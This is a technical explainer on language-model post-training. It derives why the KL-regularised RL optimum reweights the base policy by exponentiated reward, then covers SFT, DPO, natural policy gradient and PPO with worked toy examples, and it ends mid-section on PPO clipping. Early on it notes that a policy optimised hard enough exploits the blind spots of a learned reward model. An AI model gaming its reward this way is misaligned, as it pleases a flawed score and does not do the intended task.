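# Reinforcement learning as exponential reweighting of a base policy, and when supervised fine-tuning can replace it

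## What do the two training stages do?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes new text by sampling from them. Developers first pretrain it to predict what comes next in a huge body of documents. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a pretrained model that might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

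Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the answers itself, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the pattern of SFT followed by RL with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. For the SFT data, hired contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and RL trained the SFT model to produce outputs that this network scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had gone through neither stage.

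Recent pipelines use both SFT and RL, usually but not always in that order. The pipeline in *GLM-5* (2026) starts with SFT, followed by separate RL stages for reasoning, agentic tasks and general style. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) applies fine-tuning and then RL to each of its specialist models, then trains a single student to match the specialists' probabilities on text the student samples. This last step replaces the mixed-task RL stage used for the previous DeepSeek model. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a 375-billion-parameter model gets a final round of SFT after RL.

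### Tokens, answers and policies

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "learning" may be one token, or it may be two, "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain. A prompt x is the sequence of tokens that goes in, and an answer y = (y₁, …, yₘ) is the sequence that comes out. The model produces one token at a time, each conditional on everything before it, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

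π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The policy π is the probability distribution that the model assigns to answers, given a prompt. The term comes from RL, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An action can be a single token, which the model chooses given the prompt and the tokens so far, or it can be the complete answer. Many implementations treat the complete answer as the action, which also makes the mathematics below simpler.

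These probabilities get very small. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. This is one reason all the formulas use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens.

### Supervised fine-tuning copies a distribution

SFT needs pairs of prompts and answers. Write q(y | x) for the distribution that the example answers come from, whether that is a group of contractors or a stronger model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the following loss small, averaged over prompts:

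L = −Σ q(y | x) log π(y | x)

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so training instead averages −log π(y | x) over the examples in the dataset, which are treated as samples from q. The loss is high when the model gives little probability to the answers in the data. Minimising it is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the data.

There is another way to read this loss, and most of what follows depends on it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

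KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q generally changes the value. Now add and subtract Σ q log q in the SFT loss:

L = Σ q log( q / π ) − Σ q log q = KL(q ‖ π) + H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the example answers are. It does not depend on the model, so minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to compare SFT with RL, and *KDRL* (2025) writes it out line by line for the case where the data come from a teacher model.

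With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT therefore ends at π = q, its target distribution. The loss doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so if a third of the example answers are wrong, a perfectly trained model gives wrong answers a third of the time.

Practice departs from this ideal in a few ways. *KDRL* notes that implementations usually divide each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. Taken literally, that changes the target from q(y | x) to q(y | x) divided by length and renormalised, which favours short answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out examples, but they trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. Likelihood is therefore not the same as quality, which the second stage optimises directly.

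### Reinforcement learning follows a score

The RL stage needs a reward r(x, y), a number that says how good answer y is for prompt x. In InstructGPT it came from the network that had learned the contractors' rankings. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result and return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity to maximise, for one prompt, is the average reward of the policy's own answers:

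J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

The parameters affect J only through the probabilities. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, meaning the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, by the chain rule,

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

This is the policy gradient, which Lambert derives in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning*. The rewritten form is useful because its right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from π, which we can estimate by sampling. We draw some answers from the current model and score each one. For each answer, we compute the direction ∇log π(y | x) that would make it more likely and multiply that by its score. We then average the results and take a small step in that direction. Because the step changes the policy and the formula requires samples from the current policy, called on-policy data, we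 discard the old answers and draw new ones.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of SFT and RL. Both follow a weighted average of ∇log π(y | x). SFT takes its answers from a fixed dataset and gives each a weight of 1, while RL samples answers from the model and weights each by its reward.

The raw reward makes for a noisy estimate. If rewards are 0 or 1, wrong answers contribute nothing, and everything hangs on how many correct ones happen to turn up. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. This leaves the expected gradient exactly as it was:

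Σ π(y | x) b ∇log π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so an equal push on every answer has no effect. A natural choice for b is the average reward the policy earns on the prompt, and the reward minus that average is the advantage, A(x, y). Answers that score above the average have a positive advantage and become more likely, while those below it become less likely.

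The true average is unknown, so algorithms estimate it from several answers to the same prompt. In the leave-one-out version that Lambert describes, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the others. If one of four sampled answers is correct, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, also compares each answer's reward with those of its group, but calculates the advantage somewhat differently.

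### The price of moving away

Left to itself, RL will push the policy wherever the reward is highest, including places where the reward is mistaken. A network that predicts human rankings has blind spots, and a policy under enough pressure finds them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore charged the model for departing from the SFT model it had started from. The objective becomes

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

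The base policy π₀ is the fixed model that the RL stage starts from and is compared against to measure drift. Many papers call it the reference policy. It has usually been through SFT already, so it is not the same as the pretrained model. The regularisation weight β sets how much reward the objective J subtracts per nat of divergence from π₀. Replacing the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus its average under π₀, lowers J by the same amount for every policy π, so the best policy stays the same.

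The KL divergence in this penalty has the opposite order from the one in SFT. SFT minimises KL(q ‖ π), which averages over the data, while the RL penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over the policy's own answers. Zeng and colleagues call the penalty a forward KL divergence, but Chen and colleagues and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) call it reverse, so it is safer to write out the order. The penalty is infinite if π gives any probability to an answer that π₀ gives none, so for any positive β the policy can only redistribute probability among answers the base policy could already produce.

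According to Lambert, many RL recipes for reasoning tasks switch the penalty off, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several projects that got better results with β = 0. Removing the penalty is less risky when a program checks the answers, because the policy has less to exploit. The regularised objective therefore describes some real training runs better than others.

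### An example with four answers

Real models have too many possible answers to list, but a toy example with four is enough to show the arithmetic. The prompt is a mathematics problem. Answers 1 and 2 are wrong, answer 3 is the usual correct solution, and answer 4 is a correct solution that the model rarely produces.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.2 |
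| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 |

The base policy succeeds with probability 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. That is also its average reward, so each advantage is the reward minus 0.20.

If each answer has its own adjustable score, and probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, then the gradient for each score in the first policy-gradient step is the answer's probability times its advantage. For answers 1 to 4, the gradients are −0.10, −0.06, 0.12 and 0.04. Answers 3 and 4 are equally good, but the gradient for answer 3 is three times as large because the policy samples it three times as often.

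Now suppose that training has produced a policy with probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20. Success has risen to 0.50. The divergence from the base policy is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.30 log(0.30/0.50) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.30) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.15) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.05)

= −0.153 − 0.081 + 0.208 + 0.277 = 0.251 nats

Reversing the order to KL(π₀ ‖ π) gives 0.204 for the same two distributions. With β = 1, the new policy scores 0.50 − 0.251 = 0.249, which is better than the base policy's 0.20. With β = 2, it scores about zero, so the base policy is better.

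The policy 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.125 also succeeds half the time, but it keeps the base policy's proportions within the wrong answers and within the correct ones. Its divergence from the base policy is lower, at 0.223 nats. Since the reward is the same, this policy scores higher on the objective at any positive β.

### Can supervised training get there too?

For each prompt, exactly one policy maximises the regularised objective. Its probabilities are the base probabilities multiplied by exp(advantage/β) and renormalised. The regularised RL stage therefore has a target distribution that one can write down before training begins. SFT converges on the distribution its data come from, so supervised training on the right data might reach the same target.

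The appeal of replacing online RL with SFT is mainly that it could save compute. Online RL has to generate new answers at every update, which takes a lot of compute when answers or conversations are long. A supervised method could sample from the base policy once, in parallel, and then train on a fixed dataset. The crudest version, filtered SFT, trains only on the sampled answers that pass a test. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to follow the formula more closely by sampling conversations from the base policy, weighting each one by its exponentiated reward, and running SFT on the weighted data. The paper reports results that match or exceed online RL on tasks where the model gets several attempts at a problem.

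However, comparisons in academia and industry keep finding that online training on human preferences, which fits a reward model and then runs RL against it, works better than fitting the policy directly to a fixed dataset. They find this even though *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods produce the same policy under idealised assumptions. The paper also points out that sampling from one's own model cannot create information that the data did not contain.

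## Why does the best regularised policy multiply the base by exponentiated advantage?

The regularised objective trades reward against divergence from the base policy. The reward term is linear in the policy's probabilities, so maximising it alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. The divergence penalty contains the logarithm of those probabilities. When the two terms balance, the log-ratio between the new policy and the base is a linear function of reward, so the new policy is the base multiplied by the exponential of that function.

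### The optimum for one prompt

Take a single prompt x and let π be any distribution over answers, ignoring for now what a particular network can represent. We want the π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

while its probabilities add up to one. The standard tool for a constraint like this is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that charges for breaking it:

ℒ = J(π) + λ (1 − Σ π(y))

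At the optimum, the derivative of ℒ with respect to each probability π(y) is zero. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, works this out line by line:

r(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) − λ = 0

The first term is what J gains in reward when answer y gets a little more probability, and the second is what it pays in divergence. The net gain equals λ, which is the same number for every answer. If two answers had different net gains, moving probability from one to the other would raise J, so π could not be optimal. Rearranging gives

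log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = r(y)/β − (1 + λ/β)

Now exponentiate both sides. The last term becomes a constant that multiplies every answer alike, and its value has to be whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. We call its inverse Z(x):

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

The derivation did not require positive probabilities, but the optimal policy gives positive probability to every answer that the base policy could produce, however bad. This is because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as π(y) shrinks towards zero, so the net gain from restoring some probability grows without limit. The formula also needs Z(x) to be finite, which holds whenever rewards have an upper bound.

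### How far any other policy falls short

A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that we have found the only maximum. Fan settles this by noting that the objective is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets the same result without any calculus, and learns more on the way. Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

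r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z(x)

Substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The base probabilities cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is positive unless π = π*. The objective's maximum is therefore β log Z(x), and only π* reaches it.

The identity also implies that the regularised reward of any policy π is exactly β KL(π ‖ π*) below the optimum, with the divergence measured in nats. Maximising the regularised reward is therefore the same problem as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), so we can call π* the target distribution of the RL stage, just as the data distribution is the target of SFT. However, the KL divergence minimised in SFT has the target as its first argument rather than its second, which matters when the model cannot match its target exactly.

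### Reward or advantage

The exponential tilt has the advantage in the exponent, while the derivation produced the reward. They give the same policy. Let b be the base policy's average reward on the prompt, so that A(x, y) = r(x, y) − b. Then

exp( A/β ) = exp( −b/β ) · exp( r/β )

The factor exp(−b/β) multiplies the weight of every answer, so it also multiplies their sum Z(x), and it disappears in the division. Another way to see this is to compare two answers, y and y′:

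π*(y) / π*(y′) = ( π₀(y) / π₀(y′) ) · exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

Only the difference between two responses' rewards affects how the optimal policy reweights one relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in a lemma that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The baseline subtracted from the reward can therefore be the average reward, the best reward or any fixed number. The average is convenient because it keeps the numbers manageable. With rewards around 100 and β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is too large for a computer's usual number format. Scaling the rewards can change the optimal policy, since doubling all the rewards on a prompt has the same effect as halving β.

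### The four answers again

With β = 0.5, the earlier example gives each wrong answer a weight of exp(−0.2/0.5) = 0.670 and each correct answer exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.953.

| Answer | Base probability | Weight | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.220 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.670 | 0.201 | 0.132 |
| 3 (correct, common) | 0.15 | 4.953 | 0.743 | 0.487 |
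| 4 (correct, rare) | 0.05 | 4.953 | 0.248 | 0.162 |

The products add up to Z = 1.527, and dividing each one by Z gives the last column. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.649, at a divergence of 0.474 nats from the base policy.

The two correct answers keep their 3:1 ratio, and the two wrong ones keep their 5:3 ratio. The tilt moves probability between groups of answers with different rewards but preserves the proportions within each group. When rewards are only 0 or 1, its whole effect is to multiply the odds of success by exp(1/β). Here that factor is about 7.4, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.85.

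The identity lets us compare the target with the two hand-made policies from the previous section, which both succeeded half the time.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from base | Objective at β = 0.5 | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.423 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.251 | 0.375 | 0.074 |
| 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.388 | 0.046 |
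| Target | 0.649 | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0 |

In every row, the objective plus half of the last column comes to 0.412, which is β log Z when we compute Z from the raw rewards. (Computing it from the advantages gives 0.212, lower by the baseline of 0.20.)

### From whole answers to single tokens

So far an action has been a complete answer, but the target also implies a probability for each token.

Let s stand for the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Define W(s) as the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base policy might finish the answer from s. Before the first token, W is simply Z(x). The target's probability for the next token a is the total probability of the answers that continue with a, as a share of all answers that begin with s. This works out as

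π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · W(s, a) / W(s)

where (s, a) means s with a appended. To get back to the scale of rewards, define V*(s) = β log W(s). Then

π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp( (V*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β )

This is another exponential tilt, but with a new quantity in the exponent. In RL, the value of a state usually means the average reward a policy earns from there. V* is a "soft" value, which averages exponentials and then takes the logarithm, so it lies between the average reward and the highest reward still within reach. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that it is called soft because the expression approaches an ordinary maximum when the values are large. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply a slightly different version of this token-level form to language models.

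Using the ordinary advantage instead gives a different policy. The ordinary advantage is the average reward if the base policy writes token a and then continues as usual, minus the average reward from s. It is easier to estimate, because one can sample completions and average their scores. An example with two tokens shows why the policies differ.

Suppose the base policy writes A or B as its first token, with probability 0.5 each. After A, the reward is 0.5 whatever comes next. After B, the second token is c or d with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for c and 0 for d. The average reward is 0.5 after either first token, so both have zero ordinary advantage, and reweighting by exponentiated advantage leaves their probabilities unchanged. The soft values differ, because with β = 0.5, W is exp(1) = 2.718 after A and (exp(2) + 1)/2 = 4.195 after B. The target policy therefore gives B probability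 4.195/(2.718 + 4.195) = 0.607.

| Answer | Reward | Base | Tilt by ordinary advantage | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then anything | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.393 |
| B, then c | 1 | 0.250 | 0.440 | 0.534 |
| B, then d | 0 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.072 |

Both methods treat the second token identically, choosing c 88% of the time after B. The ordinary advantage is wrong at the first token because it assumes that the policy will still pick between c and d at random at the second. Since the policy will improve there too, it should favour B, where there is something to gain from that improvement. The objective is 0.500 for the base policy, 0.608 for the tilt by ordinary advantage and 0.620 for the target. Tilting by the ordinary advantage is therefore one step of improvement, which in this example achieves most of the possible gain.

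More improvement steps close the gap. The value of the improved policy after B, minus its divergence penalty, is 0.881 − 0.5 × 0.328 = 0.717. This equals the soft value after B, so tilting the base policy by these new values gives the target. With longer answers, each step makes one more token correct, counting from the end, so an answer of 1,000 tokens could in principle need 1,000 steps.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges the same limitation in its algorithm, which picks the best regularised action for one step and assumes the old policy is followed afterwards. *Q♯* (2025) raises the limitation for language models. Its method leaves the base model's weights unchanged and steers its choice of tokens with a separately trained value function. Steering with the soft values leads to the regularised optimum, but the paper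 shows that steering with the base policy's ordinary values, as earlier work did, need not.

The token-level form also assumes that each action has a certain outcome. Appending a token to a text does, but calling a search engine or waiting for a user's reply does not. If a coin toss outside the model decided between c and d in the example, the policy could no longer improve its chances after B, and the best regularised policy would stay at 50:50. Reweighting complete sequences by exp(r/β) would still give B a probability of 0.607, because it credits the policy for lucky tosses. Levine describes this effect in general terms and calls the result risk-seeking. Weighting whole conversations or tool-using sessions by their exponentiated reward is likely to produce some of this effect.

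### Where the formula came from

Language-model researchers largely rediscovered a result that control theorists already had. Dymetman traces it to Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007, who arrived at it independently. In Todorov's problems, a controller pays a KL cost for changing how a system would behave if left alone, much as the RL stage pays for changing the base policy. He called these problems linearly solvable, and the quantity W shows why. It satisfies

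W(s) = Σ π₀(a | s) W(s, a)

which is a linear equation. The usual equation for optimal control contains a maximum over actions, which makes it much harder to solve.

Roboticists used the exponential form to learn from trial and error. Reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published in 2007, samples actions from the current policy and refits the policy to them by supervised learning. It weights each action by exp(return/β), where the return is the total reward that follows the action. Relative entropy policy search, which Peters and colleagues published in 2010, replaced the penalty on divergence with a limit. It maximises the return while keeping the KL divergence from the data within ε. The Lagrange multiplier for this limit takes the place of β in the solution, so a limit and a penalty lead to the same family of policies. In practice, the engineer either chooses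 ε and computes β, or chooses β and accepts whatever divergence results.

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) applied this approach to deep neural networks. It alternates between two steps. The first reweights the current policy by exp(Q/η), where Q is a learned estimate of the return from each action and η is the counterpart of β, which MPO finds by solving a small convex problem. The second fits the network to the reweighted distribution by weighted maximum likelihood. Because MPO learns Q separately, it can compare many actions in a situation without trying each one.

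In 2009, Neumann and Peters weighted policy updates by exponentiated advantages. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses such weights in a method made up of two supervised regressions, one for the baseline and one for the policy. Its derivation maximises the improvement over the policy that collected the data, rather than the return itself, and this subtracts a baseline for each state. The method also keeps β constant and reuses data from earlier policies. On a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 5,067, while reward-weighted regression scored 181. Several differences between the methods contributed to that gap, but removing the baseline alone noticeably hurt performance.

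The baseline cancels in the target for each state, where we divide by Z. But the regression leaves out that division and trains one network on all states together, so without a baseline, the states where every action earns a high return dominate the loss. The same can happen with prompts when we train a language model this way.

Unlike the language-model objective, these robotics methods all measure divergence from the latest policy, or from a mixture of recent ones, so the base changes during training. If we apply that to complete answers with fixed rewards, the tilts compound, and k rounds at weight β produce the same policy as a single tilt of the original base at weight β/k. The objective in InstructGPT-style training has one definite target because it keeps π₀ fixed.

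### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalises to give a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base policy as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the likelihood and the target distribution as the posterior. Training the policy is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising a KL divergence from it.

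To make the analogy exact, they introduce an imaginary event, "this text is optimal", whose probability given the text is exp(r). A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward can never be positive. This restriction is minor, because we can subtract a constant from any bounded reward without changing the policy. They also set β = 1 and treat any other value as a rescaling of the reward. This assumption is more substantial, because it fixes how strongly a point of reward counts as evidence, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

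In one of their examples, the reward's scale has a natural meaning. The reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, so with β = 1 the target is the base policy's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. The reward from a program that checks mathematics fits this interpretation less well. If the checker is reliable, a wrong answer has a likelihood of zero, and the posterior for the four-answer example is 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The tilt at β = 0.5 still leaves 35% of the probability on wrong answers, as if the checker's result were only moderately strong evidence.

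The reading also assumes that the base policy is a suitable prior. Its spread of answers may well be worth preserving for matters of style, but it is less clear why the relative frequency of two mistakes should be preserved.

Korbak and colleagues argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the KL term collapses the policy onto a few high-scoring texts, while some methods that minimise a divergence without RL work well. They therefore attribute the benefit to the divergence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) develops an alternative framework, in which RL from human feedback is a special case of matching a chosen distribution.

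Korbak and colleagues propose separating the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. This separation is useful, and whether SFT can replace RL depends on it. Their case against RL is weaker now that many recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty. With β = 0 there is no posterior to approximate, so approximating one can't explain why those runs succeed. They also acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

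### Reading a reward off two policies

We can also run the formula backwards. The proof of the identity already solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

We can compute the first term for any answer from the two policies. We can't compute the second in practice, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. In the four-answer example, the first term is 0.5 log(0.487/0.15) = 0.588 for answer 3 and 0.5 log(0.220/0.50) = −0.412 for answer 1. The difference is 1, which is the true difference in reward.

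Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) turns this into a training method. It uses pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a common model of such choices, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. DPO replaces each reward with the expression above, and Z(x) cancels in the difference. The resulting loss contains only the trained policy, the base policy and the recorded choices. Minimising it fits a reward and its optimal policy at once, without a separate reward network or newly sampled answers.

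The 2023 paper tests how well the resulting policies maximise the objective. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an automatic classifier provided the true reward. At every level of divergence from the base policy, DPO earned more reward than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, even when PPO was trained on the true reward and DPO only on comparisons. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum in this small experiment.

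The inversion also works for individual tokens. *From r to Q* shows that a token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the change in soft value that the token causes. In the two-token example, these changes are 0.097 for B and 0.283 for c. They sum to 0.380, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting soft value of 0.620. The log-ratios thus divide a reward that arrives only at the end of the answer among the tokens that led to it.

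The inverted formula returns the reward for which a policy would be optimal, and almost any policy is optimal for some reward. For example, the table of comparisons includes the policy 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20. At β = 0.5, its log-ratios imply that answer 4 is worth 0.35 more than answer 3, although both are correct. They also imply that answer 3 is worth only 0.60 more than answer 1, when the true difference is 1. If we know the real rewards, we can tell from discrepancies like these that a trained policy has missed its target.

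## Do policy-gradient algorithms follow this formula?

The exponential tilt is the policy that scores highest on the regularised objective. RL algorithms improve the policy in small steps, and neither the intermediate policies nor the final one need be exponential tilts. Natural policy gradient produces an exact tilt at every step if each answer has its own adjustable score. PPO and GRPO, which developers use on language models, start from the plain gradient instead. They also limit or rescale the updates and train one network on all prompts together. Each of these choices can make the result differ from the formula.

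### Natural policy gradient

Take one prompt and give each possible answer its own score, or logit, θ(y). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′))

With step size η, plain policy gradient adds η π(y) A(y) to each logit. Natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, adds η A(y). Adding a number to a logit multiplies the probability by the exponential of that number, so the new policy is

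π_new(y) = π(y) exp( η A(y) ) / Z

This is an exponential tilt of the current policy, with 1/η in place of β.

The two methods differ in how they measure the size of a step. The plain gradient looks for the largest gain in reward per unit of change in the logits. But adding 1 to the logit of an answer with probability 0.0001 hardly changes the policy, while adding 1 to the logit of an answer with probability 0.5 changes it a lot. The natural gradient therefore measures a step by the KL divergence it causes. For small steps, this depends on the Fisher information matrix,

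F = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) ∇log π(y)ᵀ

and the natural gradient is the vector v that solves F v = ∇J. For a table of logits, multiplying F by v gives each answer the value π(y) times the difference between v(y) and the average of v under π. We need this to equal π(y) A(y), the plain gradient. Setting v = A works, because the average advantage is zero.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this update is identical to multiplicative weights, a method for repeated decisions that multiplies the weight of each option by the exponential of its payoff. Bhandari and Russo (2021), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs*, derive it as a form of mirror descent, which penalises distance from the current point. Each step finds the distribution p that maximises

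Σ p(y) A(y) − (1/η) KL( p ‖ π )

This is the regularised objective with the current policy as the base, so the previous section's derivation also solves it. As η grows, the penalty weakens and the step approaches a greedy choice of the best action, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes.

When actions are single tokens, the table needs a logit for every token at every point in the text, and A is the ordinary advantage under the current policy. A single step then has the limitation seen in the two-token example. But natural policy gradient re-estimates the advantages after each step, so it gradually accounts for the improvement in later tokens.

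### The plain gradient favours common answers

In the four-answer example, one plain step with η = 1 changes the logits by −0.10, −0.06, +0.12 and +0.04, the gradients given earlier. Answer 3's logit rises more than answer 4's, so the ratio of their probabilities goes from 3:1 to 3.25:1. A natural step changes the logits by −0.2, −0.2, +0.8 and +0.8 and leaves the ratio at 3:1.

The difference builds up over many steps. For very small steps, we can solve exactly for the path the policy takes under the plain gradient, because exp(−θ(y)) changes at the same rate for all answers with the same reward. The table compares the two methods when each reaches a success rate of 0.649, the target's rate at β = 0.5.

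| Answer | Base | Exponential tilt | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.220 | 0.196 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.132 | 0.156 |
| 3 (correct, common) | 0.15 | 0.487 | 0.581 |
| 4 (correct, rare) | 0.05 | 0.162 | 0.067 |

Under the plain gradient, answer 3's probability nearly quadruples while answer 4's rises by a third, and their ratio reaches 8.6:1. The policy's divergence from the base is 0.522 nats, compared with 0.474 for the tilt with the same reward. If training continues without a penalty, the success rate approaches 1 and answer 3 takes almost all the probability. The calculation uses exact gradients, so none of this is due to sampling noise.

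The factor π(y) also makes plain policy gradient slow to learn from rare answers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the number of steps can grow exponentially or faster in the worst case, because the best action's probability is too close to zero. Bhandari and Russo guarantee fast convergence for natural policy gradient, but they warn that their results do not extend to plain gradient steps on the logits.

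### A penalty towards the previous policy or the original one

Natural policy gradient penalises distance from the latest policy, so its tilts compound like those of the robotics methods. With whole answers and fixed rewards, each step adds η r(y) to the logit, up to a constant, so after k steps

log( π_k(y) / π₀(y) ) = k η r(y) + constant

Every policy along the way is an exponential tilt of the base, but the tilt keeps growing.

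A penalty towards the fixed base changes this. The objective now contains β KL(π ‖ π₀), and its policy gradient is the same as if the reward were r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ). (The logarithm itself depends on the parameters, but that adds only Σ π ∇log π, which is zero.) Write L_k(y) for the log-ratio after k steps. The natural gradient gives

L_{k+1}(y) = L_k(y) + η ( r(y) − β L_k(y) ) + constant

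Starting from L₀ = 0, the solution is

L_k(y) = ( r(y)/β ) · ( 1 − (1 − ηβ)^k ) + constant

If ηβ is less than 1, the power shrinks towards zero and the log-ratio converges to r(y)/β, which gives the target distribution. Each intermediate policy is a weaker tilt of the base policy. If ηβ is exactly 1, the first step reaches the target.

The table gives success rates for the four-answer example with η = 0.2 and, in the last column, β = 0.5.

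| Steps | Penalty towards previous policy only | With added penalty towards fixed base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 0.649 | 0.479 |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 0.646 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.649 |

The run without a fixed penalty passes through the target at step 10, because 10 × 0.2 = 1/β. Stopping early can therefore replace the penalty.

Given enough steps, the fixed penalty also corrects the plain gradient's bias toward common answers. The plain gradient for each logit is π(y) times the amount by which r(y) − βL(y) exceeds its average. If every answer has some probability, these gradients are all zero only when r(y) − βL(y) is the same for every answer, which is the condition that defines the target. Plain and natural gradients therefore lead to the same final policy when β > 0. With β = 0, as in many recipes for reasoning models, the path training takes determines how it divides probability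 among equally good answers.

### What clipping changes

The Fisher matrix of a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries. Trust region policy optimisation, a 2015 algorithm closely related to natural policy gradient, uses approximations. PPO, from 2017, uses ordinary gradients and clipping.

PPO samples a batch of answers from the current policy, now called π_old, and takes several gradient steps on that batch. Let ρ = π(y)/π_old(y) be the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes out the clipped objective by the sign of the advantage:

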